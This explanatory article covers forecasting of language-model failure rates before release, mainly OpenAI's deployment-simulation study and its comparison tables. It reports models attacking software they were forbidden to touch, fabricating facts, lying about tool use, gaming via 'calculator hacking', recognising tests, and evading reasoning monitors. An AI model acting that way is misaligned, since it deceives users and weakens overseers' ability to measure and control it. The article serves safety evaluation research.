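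In September 2026, AISI reported how often models in a simulated security test attacked software they had no permission to touch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 per cent. A forecast for Astra based on the rate of its predecessor, Sol, would have been too low by a factor of nearly five. Astra's rate is not an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, and it warns that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

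A failure rate of zero is especially unsafe to carry over to a new model, because the old model may have been unable to do the harm. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. This test measured capability rather than misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also notes that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended and that nobody was defending the network.

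### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests the alternative, in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of failure that are not yet on the list.
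4. Fix the instructions for a grading model, one set per category of failure. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of the models' use.

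Eleven of the 20 failure categories concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies. Because the forecasts and the later rates both rely on its grades, they can agree even when much of a rare category's rate comes from replies it flagged by mistake.

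The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models' release. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

### Two simpler forecasts

The study compares the simulation with two methods that require less computation. One uses each failure's rate in the previous model as the forecast for the new one.

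The other starts from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test made of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. A model's failure rate on this test is far higher than in ordinary use, so the researchers treated it as an indicator and calibrated it on past outcomes. For each of nine disallowed-content categories, they fitted a straight line

log *q* = α log *x* + β,

where *x* is a model's failure rate on the test and *q* its failure rate in real use. They then put GPT-5.4's test result into the formula.

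Each line has two parameters and is fitted to only three points, one each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For violent wrongdoing, the published rates give a slope of about −0.6, so a model that fails more often on the test gets a lower forecast for real use. For non-violent wrongdoing, the slope is about 0.8, but GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The researchers therefore estimated the rates with the Jeffreys prior described earlier, which made the forecast depend on the number of test prompts. The forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 11.4. With ten times as many test prompts and still no failures, the forecast would have been about six times lower.

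### How accurate the forecasts were

The next table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Failure | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Simulated forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
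| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times too low. The old rate would have been a more accurate forecast.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the study, reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The simulation's advantage over the old rate varied between releases. The next table gives the geometric mean error factor, calculated from the published rates, for the nine disallowed-content categories covered by the challenging prompts.

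| Forecast | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model's rate | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Simulation | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Fit from challenging prompts | – | – | 2.9 |

The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, mentioned earlier, does not show this, because some failures are always much more common than others, so any sensible forecast correlates well with the outcome. In the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation with the actual rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

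The researchers formally compared the methods on GPT-5.4 using the log score, averaged over replies. They took the difference between two methods' scores in each category and averaged it over the categories. If neither method is better, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. They therefore computed the average for every combination of signs (about a million for 20 categories) and calculated the share that favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual average did. When they compared the simulation with the previous model's rate, this share was 0.66, so the test gave no sign of an overall improvement.

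This test is weak evidence in either direction because its result depends heavily on a few common failures. The forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the one for extremism by 3.5, but the first error worsened the log score about 40 times as much. Leaving out fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average, while leaving out lying about tools would have made its average much worse.

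The simulation did better than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the fit after seeing the outcomes. The original March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not clearly beat either method (*p* = 0.64 and 0.13).

### Forecasting the direction of change

The simulation looks much better at predicting whether a failure will become more or less common. Across the three releases, disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the prompts' six misses were ties in the extremism category, where no model had failed the test. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts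 9 times.

OpenAI's announcement compares the simulation with the previous model's rate only for categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which failure rates will change. Selecting them afterwards also favors the simulation, because the previous model's rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor in every selected category. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the other 9.

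A developer can instead look at the categories where the simulation forecasts a large change. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate differed from the old rate by a factor of more than 1.5 in eight categories. The simulated rate was closer to the actual rate in four of them, including lying about tools, and the old rate was closer in the other four, including calculator hacking. A large forecast change is therefore a good reason to read the simulated replies, but not yet a reason to trust the simulated rate.

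### Where the errors came from

A simulated rate can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users start sending different messages. After release, the researchers could separate the two by also replaying conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. If *F* is the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, *G* the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations and *R* the real rate, then

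*F*/*R* = (*F*/*G*) × (*G*/*R*).

The first factor measures the effect of the change in conversations, and the second measures the effect of an unrealistic simulation. They can cancel, for example when one is 2 and the other is ½.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the errors arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product. They have since fixed this, but they did not test the fix in the published forecasts.

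A developer can look for this kind of error before release by simulating the old model too. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, well below the real 56.0. Multiplying that real rate by the ratio of the two models' simulated rates gives a GPT-5.4 forecast of 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the uncorrected 36.5. Across all nine disallowed-content categories, this correction would have reduced the typical error for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but increased it for GPT-5.1, mainly because the old rate for extremism was only 0.1 per 100,000.

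Changes in the conversations mattered less for the worst errors, but they make the failure rate being forecast less stable. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. The reverse was true only in the most variable categories. Users' behaviour was not the only cause, because OpenAI also changed its models' standing instructions during this time. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, but conclude that replaying the most recent ones would probably have worked better. A forecast should also state which weeks it covers.

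### Failures that nobody has listed

The search in step 3 looks for new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their automated search would have caught it before that release. They already knew about it when they checked this, and it was fairly common, so the result is limited evidence that the search would find an unfamiliar failure.

A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after release found no new kind of failure. If the search always notices a failure that appears at least ten times, and there are at most ten new kinds, this rules out with 95 per cent confidence any new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The first assumption is doubtful. OpenAI says that simulated conversations can practically measure failure rates down to 1 in 200,000 messages. Rarer failures need the extrapolation methods described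 earlier.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the study repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. This public collection dates from 2023 and 2024, and its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9 per cent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would fail more often, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

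Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which the graders for deception rely on. Without the reasoning, the error factor for the misalignment categories on WildChat rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT users, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

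Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so the researchers used GPT-5.2 to measure in three ways how well the simulation avoids this problem. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript as a test or real use. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and another searched it for any mention of how the model was being overseen or graded ("metagaming").

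| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The first column is less impressive than it looks, because each simulated transcript is a real conversation with only the last reply replaced. The classifier was also applied to finished transcripts, so its results measure how recognisable a test is rather than whether the model took the conversation to be a test while replying. The other two columns are better evidence because they come from the model's own reasoning.

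In their reasoning, the models mentioned tests less often in the simulation than in real use. One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because tool errors and other surprises, which make models suspect a test, may be rarer in simulation. The researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misalignment, so if the reply is right, the simulation omits some of the situations in which models misbehave.

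### Agents that use tools

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and an unreleased model cannot safely repeat them on live systems. For about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model simulate each tool's response. To make the responses realistic, they gave this model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

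GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated runs of the same task. It mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6 per cent of pairs without these aids and in 49.5 per cent with them. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that it could not tell them apart. A stronger model might still see a difference. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4's own work, the misalignment rates were close to the real ones. They also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories, but the study does not compare this forecast with what happened.

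OpenAI later compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of internal coding work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the simulation produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra misbehaved about half as often as Sol in this simulation, but nearly five times as often in AISI's security test. Both results can be correct because the tasks were different. Ordinary coding work seldom offers an opportunity for a supply-chain attack, so simulating that work provides little evidence of how the model will behave when it has such an opportunity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

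Weaker detection could also partly explain the lower number of flags. In a safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where they were instructed to try. If a new model's reasoning reveals less than the old one's, the same grader will find fewer failures even if the model fails just as often.

### Who has checked the results

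OpenAI produced all the results of the deployment simulation study, using models, conversations and a grader that it supplied. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* summarises the findings without an outside check. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, and no other laboratory appears to have published comparable forecasts together with the rates later observed.

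The public registration lets outsiders verify what OpenAI forecast and when. The researchers also disclosed two of their own errors, even though correcting them made the simulation look worse against both simpler methods. But outsiders cannot verify the actual failure rates, because the conversations are private. To do so, an auditor would need a random sample of real replies, the grader's instructions and enough human labels to measure the grader's mistakes.
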